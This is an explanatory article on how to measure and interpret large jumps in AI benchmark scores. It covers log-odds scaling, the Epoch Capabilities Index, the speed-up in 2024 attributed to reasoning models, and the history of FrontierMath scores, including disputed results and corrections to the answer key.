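# Large jumps in AI benchmark scores: what they mean and whether they predict further gains

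## How a jump in benchmark scores is measured

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions or a collection of bugs to repair in real software. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Most new models beat the previous one by a modest margin, but occasionally there is a score jump, a rise between successive models that is large compared with earlier rises on the same benchmark.

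The size of a jump in benchmark scores depends heavily on the scale used to measure it, and we need to know the size before we can judge what the jump means. A big jump may mean that AI has become more capable in general and that the next model will also improve sharply. It may also mean very little, for instance because most of the questions happened to be slightly too hard for the older model.

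### Why percentage points mislead

The obvious way to measure a jump is to subtract the old score from the new one, but equal differences can represent very different changes. Suppose three models each gain 20 percentage points on their predecessors. The first goes from 2 percent to 22, so it can do more than a fifth of a test that its predecessor could do almost none of. The second goes from 40 to 60, which cuts errors by a third. The third goes from 75 to 95, so the share of questions answered wrongly falls from a quarter to a twentieth, a reduction of four fifths.

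A benchmark score can be expressed as odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. A score of 75 percent is 3 to 1, and 95 percent is 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, changes by the same amount whenever the odds are multiplied by the same factor.

| Rise in score | Odds before | Odds after | Odds multiply by | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
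| 2% to 22% | 1 to 49 | 1 to 3.5 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| 40% to 60% | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.25 | 0.8 |
| 75% to 95% | 3 to 1 | 19 to 1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |

On this scale the jump from 2 percent is more than three times the size of the jump from 40 percent.

Log-odds need careful interpretation when scores are near 0 or 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one will both score 0 percent, while a very good model and an even better one will both score 100 percent. A benchmark can only distinguish between models that score in between. It is saturated once the best models all score near the top.

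Blind guessing on four-option questions earns 25 percent, so the bottom of the range is not always zero. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for guessing on one benchmark by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the distance between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score. On a four-option test, a rise from 27 to 47 percent is a gain of about 0.9 in raw log-odds. After the correction, the rise is from about 3 to 29 percent, a gain of 2.7. Faulty questions can also lower the highest attainable score. If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores about 95 percent.

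### From ability to score

Log-odds may look like an arbitrary choice of ruler. The reason for using them comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one common scale. Its usual formula for the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the question, in the same units. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50 percent. The letter a stands for the question's discrimination, or slope: how sharply the chance of success climbs as ability passes difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Rearranging the formula gives

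ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds. If the formula holds, a rise in log-odds equals the rise in ability multiplied by a, whatever the model's starting score. The same rise in ability can add more or fewer percentage points depending on that score.

Percentage scores can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose a benchmark's questions all have the same difficulty and a slope of a = 2, and ability rises by exactly one unit with every release. If the first model is 1.5 units below the benchmark's difficulty, the second 0.5 below, the third 0.5 above and the fourth 1.5 above, their expected scores are about 5, 27, 73 and 95 percent. The gains of 22, 46 and 22 points look like a breakthrough at the third release and a slowdown at the fourth, although ability rose by the same amount each time. One more release at each end would score about 1 and 99 percent, making the first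 and last gains only about 4 points.

A gentler slope makes the jump much smaller. With a = 0.5, the same four models score about 32, 44, 56 and 68 percent, rising about 12 points each time.

How steeply a benchmark's scores rise with ability depends largely on how its designers spread the difficulty of the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a test of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to small differences in ability, but only within a narrow band. If the difficulties vary widely, the test measures a wider range of ability, but it has fewer questions at each level and its results are noisier. Jumps are therefore more likely on a benchmark whose questions are similar in difficulty. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* notes that ten points gained early on may reflect a very different amount of progress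 from ten points gained later, because scores depend on which tasks the designers chose to include.

### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for tracking progress only during the short time when the best models score in its middle range. To track progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version of the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

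Ho and colleagues apply the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. They note that with only one benchmark, this amounts to taking the log-odds of the score. The extra information comes from having the same model take several benchmarks.

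In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scores 78 percent on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The model is the same, so the gap must come from the tests. With scores from enough models that took both benchmarks, researchers can determine how far apart the two are in difficulty. They can then place a model that has taken only the first on the same scale as a model that has taken only the second.

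The paper's dataset contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

The units are still arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions, as does adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties. Epoch AI sets the scale of its current index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point difference is meaningful only in comparison with other differences, and it does not mean that GPT-5 is "15 percent more capable". Anthropic's own version, the AECI, relies largely on internal benchmarks, so its values cannot be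 compared with the public ones.

The index requires at least four benchmark results per model, and a model's value can shift when results for other models are added. Because the method uses average scores rather than individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight. The biggest problem for studying jumps is that difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which are the ones where a jump makes news. Few models do well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these tests are.

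### Whether the units are equal

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability, including the ECI, can support such a claim.

The claim requires an interval scale, on which each unit is always the same amount. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 1 to 2 degrees is as much warming as going from 2 to 3, even though 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. Lewis argues that a test score works this way only if it corresponds almost exactly to the skill being tested, and that skill corresponds almost exactly to whatever people care about. Ranking test-takers requires much less. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone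 who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50 percent better.

Item response theory does not get around this, because the length of its units depends on the curve it uses. Under the logistic curve, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit and from 27 to 88 percent as three. A different curve would give different distances, and it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the two fitted almost equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.864 and 0.868. The method also gives every benchmark the same basic curve, shifted and stretched, though there is no obvious reason a chess test and a coding test should share one.

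The choice of scale can change how large a recent gain in AI capability appears. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. ECI values have risen roughly linearly, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend plotted on different scales. If time horizon were the true measure of capability and it doubled every six months, the latest seven months would always contain more progress than all of earlier history. On the ECI, the same seven months would show about as much progress as any other seven months.

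Lewis also cites the index paper's finding that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had felt that the later step was smaller. The paper offers two explanations for the mismatch: more models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there is little data on the older models. Lewis suggests a simpler explanation, that the sizes of the gaps come from the modelling assumptions and need not match anyone's sense of progress.

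There is still a good case for using the index. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, and when a reader offered this as partial support for the ECI, Lewis agreed that it points to some general sense of "more capable". The index also predicts METR's time horizons, which are a separate measure. Ho and colleagues used about 60 percent of the models to fit a line from capability scores to the logarithm of the time horizons, and the line had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. A few of these did better than the index, but on no more than 13 models each.

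Lewis also concedes that the intervals are not completely arbitrary, since capability is surely closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the power of 250. Lewis thinks this is far too low a bar, and that seems right for comparing GPT-3 with GPT-5. Comparing a jump with the rises just before it is less demanding. If the amount of capability that one point represents changes slowly, comparisons across a long range will be badly off, but comparisons between neighbouring rises will still be fairly accurate. They become unreliable if the scale changes suddenly, which can happen when a group of new benchmarks favours skills that new models have just acquired. An ECI jump is therefore decent evidence of an unusually large advance, and better evidence if the set of benchmarks stayed much the same before and after it.

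### Sampling error on a short test

The measures above do not account for sampling error, which is large on short tests. With n problems and a true success rate p, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 40 problems and a success rate of 50 percent, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, and the usual 95 percent margin is about 15 points either way. With 1,000 problems, the margin would be about 3 points.

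Comparing two models adds uncertainty, since both scores are uncertain. Suppose the old model solves 16 of the 40 problems and the new one solves 24, a rise from 40 to 60 percent. If the two had been tested on separate samples of problems, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 points, slightly more than the 20-point rise.

Both models are usually tested on the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem gives more information than comparing their totals. If the new model solves all 16 problems that the old model solved and 8 more, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 1 percent of the time. If it solves 14 new problems but fails 6 that the old model solved, the total is still 24, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 percent of the time. The published percentages would be the same in both cases, so they can't show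 which one happened.

Log-odds make the measured jump more sensitive to single problems when scores are low. If an older model solves 1 of 40 problems and a newer one solves 9, the log-odds rise by 2.4. If the older model had solved one more by luck, the rise would be 1.7. If it had solved none, its log-odds would be undefined and the jump would have no finite size.

Selective reporting adds to the noise, because a developer who tests a model on twenty benchmarks and announces the largest gain will tend to pick one where luck helped. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. It reduces the effect by including its own test runs and data from independent leaderboards that report results whatever the outcome.

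### The harness and the release date

A benchmark score reflects both a model and its harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and computing budget used to run it. Ho and colleagues say that scores often depend heavily on the harness. They add that the results they took from outside sources generally do not use the same software set-up for different models, whereas Epoch AI's own runs keep it consistent.

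If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem in a single attempt, and the harness makes four independent attempts and uses a program to pick out any correct answer, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. The score more than doubles with no change to the model. Real gains from repeated attempts would usually be smaller, because most tests mix problems that the model nearly always solves with problems that it never solves. But if the old score came from one attempt and the new one from four, part of the jump comes from the harness, and measuring that part requires rerunning both models under the same conditions.

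Release timing also distorts jumps. If two companies improve at the same pace, one that releases a model once a year will show one large jump, while one that releases a model every three months will show four small ones. The choice of predecessor matters just as much. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 1.60, o3 at its high setting 2.51 and GPT-5 at its high setting 2.65. GPT-5 therefore scored 1.05 higher than GPT-4, its predecessor by name, but only 0.14 higher than o3, which OpenAI had released about four months before GPT-5. Per year between releases, the two gains are nearly the same, at a little under 0.45 units.

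The first step in measuring any jump is therefore to divide it by the time it took. Trend lines can still mislead, because a burst of releases puts many points into a short period and can look like faster progress. One of Epoch AI's remedies is to draw a line between successive record-setting models and take a value from it for every day, so that a month with many releases gets no more weight than a month with few.

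### Outlier, level shift or slope change

If a jump passes these checks, what it predicts depends on what kind of jump it is. As a made-up example, suppose models come out at equal intervals and the first three score 100, 105 and 110 on a scale like the ECI. The fourth would score 115 if the earlier trend continued, but it scores 125.

| Kind of jump | Release 4 | Release 5 | Release 6 | Release 7 |
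|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 125 | 120 | 125 | 130 |
| Level shift | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| Slope change | 125 | 140 | 155 | 170 |

An outlier is a model that scores far above the trend and whose successors return to the trend. The developer may have used an unusual amount of computing power on that model, or its score may be partly due to luck. The next model should then score 120, below the outlier's score. The frontier is the best score reached by any model up to a given date. On a chart of the frontier, an outlier looks like a leap followed by a plateau, because no later model sets a record until the seventh release.

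A level shift is a one-time rise after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher starting point. A new training method that every later model keeps using could produce one. For example, if scores rose by 5 per model before the jump and the fourth model scored 125 after it, the fifth should score 130.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the table, the gain per release rises from 5 points to 15, so the fourth model is the first at the new rate, and the fifth should score 140. The slope ratio is the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it, which is 3 here.

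That ratio depends on the chosen date. In the level-shift row, the rate from the fourth release onwards is 5 points per release, the same as before, so the ratio is 1. If the count starts one release earlier, at 110, the later models gain an average of 7.5 points per release and the ratio becomes 1.5, which makes a single step look like an acceleration. Real data can also contain both a step and a faster trend, so one of the curves in Epoch AI's trend tests allows for both.

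When the fourth model comes out, all three rows of the table are identical. The fifth release begins to distinguish them, provided that noise does not hide a gap of 10 points. A mixture of a step and a faster trend takes longer to recognise. Statistical detectors are of limited help. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average.

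## Reasoning models in 2024: a jump followed by faster progress

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in writing before answering it. The full o1 followed in December. These were the first prominent reasoning models. Epoch AI's data show a jump in the ECI frontier around that time, followed by faster growth than in the previous year and a half. It is less certain how much faster progress became and how much of the change is due to reasoning models.

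### What OpenAI changed

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, and in later stages they train it to follow instructions. For o1, OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and the training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests.

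Models trained this way write out long reasoning before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails. A language model runs its network once for every word or word fragment it writes, so an answer that follows 5,000 words of reasoning takes far more computation than a direct reply of 50 words. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning, written reasoning and greater computation per answer all spread within the same few months. Trend data alone can't separate their effects.

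The jump was large for this index. The top score had risen less than 4 points in 15 months, from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Six months later, o1 scored 142.7. OpenAI's best model without long reasoning that autumn, the November version of GPT-4o, scored 129.4.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it built its reasoning model R1 on top of its ordinary model V3 and released the two less than four weeks apart. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90 percent confidence intervals do not overlap, so the jump looks real. By the estimate Epoch AI uses, the extra training for R1 took less than a fifth as much computation as V3's pre-training.

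### How much faster

Epoch AI first estimated the change in pace from 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, keeping only the 17 data points at which the record rose. It fitted two straight lines joined end to end, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

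A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI also compared the two on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. The bent line scored 43.6 and the straight one 48.8, a difference that makes the bent line about 13.5 times better supported (e^(5.2/2)). The estimates are still uncertain because they rest on only 17 data points. When Epoch AI resampled the data and refitted the lines, the middle 90 percent of slope ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the bend fell anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

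A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, fits one trend line to the ordinary models that set records among ordinary models and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The ordinary models gained 6 points a year and the reasoning models gained 14.

| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest data | December 2021 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Last record in the fit | November 2025 | June 2026 |
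| What divides the two lines | A date chosen by the fit | The type of model |
| Room for a one-time step | No | Yes |
| Points a year, earlier or ordinary models | 8.3 | 6 |
| Points a year, later or reasoning models | 15.5 | 14 |

Much of the gap between 8.3 and 6 comes from the starting point. The first analysis includes the steep climb of 2022, when the best score went from about 110 to nearly 119 within a few months. The second begins with GPT-4, which sat about 3 points above its own trend line, and a high starting point flattens the line that follows. (Refits of the index moved most leading models by only a point or so.)

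The other difference is that joined lines can't include a step. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the ordinary line at about 132.6, a step of nearly 5 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. A joined fit can only account for the step by bending early and then climbing more steeply, which would explain both the slope of 15.5 and the odd date of the bend, five months before o1-preview came out. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it meets the ordinary line in early February 2024.

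But progress may also have picked up before o1. The figure of 6 points a year averages two very different years. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February 2024, the best score rose by 0.3 points. Over the next twelve months, up to GPT-4.5, ordinary models gained 11 points, so they were improving faster than 6 points a year when reasoning models overtook them. Perhaps they too benefited from better training after pre-training, or perhaps GPT-4 was so far ahead that everyone else needed a year to catch up.

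The speed-up also looks smaller over longer periods. Epoch AI finds that the time horizon measured by METR grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or a doubling about every six months in both cases. The evidence for faster progress is therefore good when compared with 2023 and early 2024, but weaker when compared with the whole period since GPT-3, partly because the scores of early models are so uncertain. The interval for GPT-3.5 on the extended index, for example, spans 18 points.

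### Four metrics and eight curves

The joined lines fit the data better than a single straight line, but Epoch AI had not yet compared them with a smooth curve. If capability grows exponentially, the apparent break in 2024 was just the point where the curve became steep enough to notice, and the curve should keep getting steeper. Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared these possibilities on four metrics.

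Two of the metrics were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built by applying item response theory to individual questions from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. Epoch AI built the fourth similarly from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each metric, where y is the score and t is the time in years.

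| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | One line per type of model | A step, a new pace, or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | A change only if the data justify it |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises; how quickly depends on p |
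| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies at regular intervals |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on models released after the data used to fit it. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which updates the forecast with each new model. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors again at each step, until it reached the end of the data.

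Extrapolating from earlier scores could produce large errors. On the current index, a straight line fitted to the five record scores from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 130 for mid-December 2024, almost 13 points below o1's score.

Epoch AI measured forecast errors for the next data point and over windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance, because a shorter window hardly counts as forecasting and a longer one leaves too few rounds. It also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four. It also dropped single observations or short blocks of data to see whether another curve would rank first.

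On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate trends for reasoning and ordinary models did best overall. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of ordinary models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, however, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The split also benefited somewhat from what was known by 2026, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models separately.

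The records since then fit a steady pace better than a rising one. The frontier gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. These rates could also fit an exponential that accelerates slowly enough, but they are harder to reconcile with a curve that goes to infinity in the near future.

WeirdML V2 showed neither a jump nor a faster trend, and a single line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is not what developers have been training for. It also notes that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The study could therefore have missed a real break.

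### Code, mathematics and shared errors

The three metrics that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success, which is much easier to get for a math problem with a numerical answer than for a business plan. But WeirdML V2 is also scored by a program, and it did not accelerate. Automatic scoring may be necessary for the speed-up but not sufficient, if the gains also depend on developers having trained models under similar conditions.

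Agreement among the three is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover many of the same models and, according to Epoch AI's guide to the index, the general ECI includes the mathematics and software benchmarks. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, for example, count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. If developers began to train more directly for popular benchmarks in late 2024, all three trends would steepen together, and Epoch AI accepts that such training can inflate a model's score.

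The metrics can also share errors in their questions. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news item on Epoch AI's own review, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. But a trend depends on the gaps between models' scores, which can change even if the rankings don't. The April study came before the corrections.

Still, wrong answer keys seem unlikely to create a false acceleration. A wrong key lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's, since the weak model would have failed the problem anyway. That should hold down the newest scores and make progress look slower. Other kinds of errors could have a different effect. Epoch AI has since expanded its auditing into a wider project, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

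Domain scores give some idea of how uneven the gains are. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's model at 166 on the general index, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. The 6-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress at the current pace, which is noticeable but small next to the roughly 25 points that the frontier gained between o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. However, reinforcement learning suits both domains, so the gap between them may not show how uneven the gains are elsewhere.

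There is little evidence outside them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This is a reason not to read the index as a measure of professional competence. The result doesn't show whether progress on such work sped up, because that would require results on the same tasks from older models, including some from before o1.

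### Whether the boost is temporary

The main argument that the faster pace will not last is that developers can scale up reinforcement learning quickly only while it uses a small share of total computation. If it starts at 1 percent of the computation spent on pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9 percent, a second raises it by a further 82 percent, and a third multiplies it by 5.5. If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain in capability, the first gain requires little extra computation, but the third may be too expensive. Progress should then slow towards its old rate, from a higher level, and the "faster trend" would turn out to be a level shift that took two or three years.

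There are signs that AI companies quickly used up their room to increase reinforcement learning without adding much to total training computation. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used roughly 10 percent as much computation as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. These are rough guesses about companies that publish little. If the figure for Grok 4 is close to 100 percent, xAI had little of that room left by the middle of 2025, and a slowdown should have begun to show in 2026.

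The frontier kept advancing faster than its old rate in the first half of 2026. If it had returned to that rate after GPT-5, the top score would have reached about 155 by June, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The record rose by 7.4 points between December 2025 and June 2026, or about 15 points a year.

Progress was slower over the summer. In Epoch AI's September data, the strongest July releases, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about a point below Claude Fable 5, and by late August the frontier was 2.5 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in Lee's figures. The trend line reaches 166 in late September, and the score falls within the 90 percent prediction band for any date from September to late November. This holds even after allowing for the effect of refitting, which had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about a point. One slow summer is roughly what we would expect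 when releases are unevenly spaced.

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation per answer, which makes each answer more expensive. In Epoch AI's data, the Pro version of GPT-5 scored only 0.3 points above the standard one. The margin was 1.8 points for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. The uncertainty on each score is about as large as these margins, so the pattern could be partly noise, but it hints that a growing share of OpenAI's record scores came from the extra computation. Without the Pro versions, progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 comes to about 12 points a year, which is lower than the headline figure but still about twice the rate for ordinary models.

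Some people have expected reinforcement learning to bring another big jump once developers have better practice tasks, because they think the tasks used so far have been poor. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concludes that such a jump is unlikely. The record so far is consistent with that conclusion, since better practice tasks have presumably been arriving all along and the ECI has stayed close to a straight line.

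None of this refutes the cost argument, which did not predict when progress would slow. The slowdown may have been delayed by larger total budgets or by other improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to large bets on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. If pre-training is again supplying much of the gain, reinforcement learning could already be giving diminishing returns while the frontier keeps its pace. The ECI would look the same if returns to reinforcement learning were holding steady. Distinguishing the two cases would require knowing how much each stage of training added to a model's score, which the leading developers rarely publish.

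## FrontierMath: from under 2 percent to full marks

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks behind the trends above, in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 percent of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem in the hardest tier. Most of this rise came from better models, but scores also changed with the tools and computing budgets that testers gave them. Epoch AI also found errors in 42 percent of the problems, and the corrections alone probably added more than 20 points to some scores at once.

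### Hard problems with short answers

Professional mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and Epoch AI has published only twelve of them. The original version had 350 problems. Tiers 1 to 3 held 300 of these, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, added later, held 50 research-level problems, some of which can take an expert weeks.

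Every problem has a short final answer, typically a whole number or an exact expression. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the test procedure. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a Python function. A program runs the function and gives one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. The model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per problem, counting what it reads and what it writes, but it must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000.

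This makes grading easy and objective, but a model can earn the point without proving anything. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two Tier 4 problems that OpenAI models solved. He judged both solutions valid but said they relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem author, however, thinks models get his problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it.

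### What OpenAI can see

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the first 300 FrontierMath problems. It has all the problems and all the solutions except those to a holdout set of about 50. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

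Epoch AI also needed permission to name the funder, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who it was. Epoch AI has since said it should have pushed harder for openness. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders can't easily check this promise, so the main safeguard is the material OpenAI does not have.

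OpenAI has the text of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI shares neither the text nor the solutions of the other 20. The 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3 are therefore less protected than those in Tier 4, because OpenAI lacks only their solutions. A developer could in principle have a model attempt such a problem many times and train it towards the answer it reaches most often.

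### Two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath. No earlier model had scored above 2 percent. Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). In that test, o3 scored about 10 percent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggested that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation per problem, or used different problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch AI tested on 290. The different problems probably don't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and if the larger set contains the smaller one, those 45 would be more than 15 percent of the larger set.

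The model had changed too. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning benchmark and had tested o3 before its release. The foundation said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. A member of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had optimised the public version for speed and practical use.

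The smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that OpenAI gave its score as over 32 percent, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent. Epoch AI again suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation or a different set of problems. OpenAI's test conditions therefore probably raised both models' scores, whatever else had changed in o3.

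The choice of starting figure affects how fast later progress appears. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved 29 percent of Tiers 1 to 3 in a single attempt on Epoch AI's harness. That is four points above OpenAI's figure of 25 percent from December, but nearly triple the 10 percent Epoch AI measured four months before GPT-5's release. The comparison with Epoch AI's figure is better because the same organisation ran both tests on the same set of problems.

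### Tier 4 before the correction

In October 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record by solving 6 of the 48 private problems, or 13 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs, one done by hand on the ChatGPT website, where the model could search the web, and one on the usual harness. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same, so a difference of one or two problems between models means little.

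The next month, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were hitting it more often. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached 19 percent, and in January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, or 31 percent. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that staff ran this test by hand on the ChatGPT website, after technical problems with the harness.

Joel Hass, the topologist who wrote one of the newly solved problems, suggested a harder version, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. This is small but useful evidence that the model did more than recall a memorised answer, because the answer to the original would not have solved the harder version.

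GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems, or 38 percent, including one that no model had solved before. According to a preliminary account in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work on that problem. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows web search because the problems are private and mathematicians look things up too, but a point earned this way partly reflects skill at finding papers.

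The last record on the old version was 39.6 percent, or 19 problems solved. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* leaderboard, which draws mostly on Epoch AI's data, lists this score for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 but does not list who ran the test.

### The correction of June 2026

Doubts about the problems had come up before. The LessWrong essay had pointed out that the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula, and the problem's author confirmed it. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grading program and one with a faulty statement. In May it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems.

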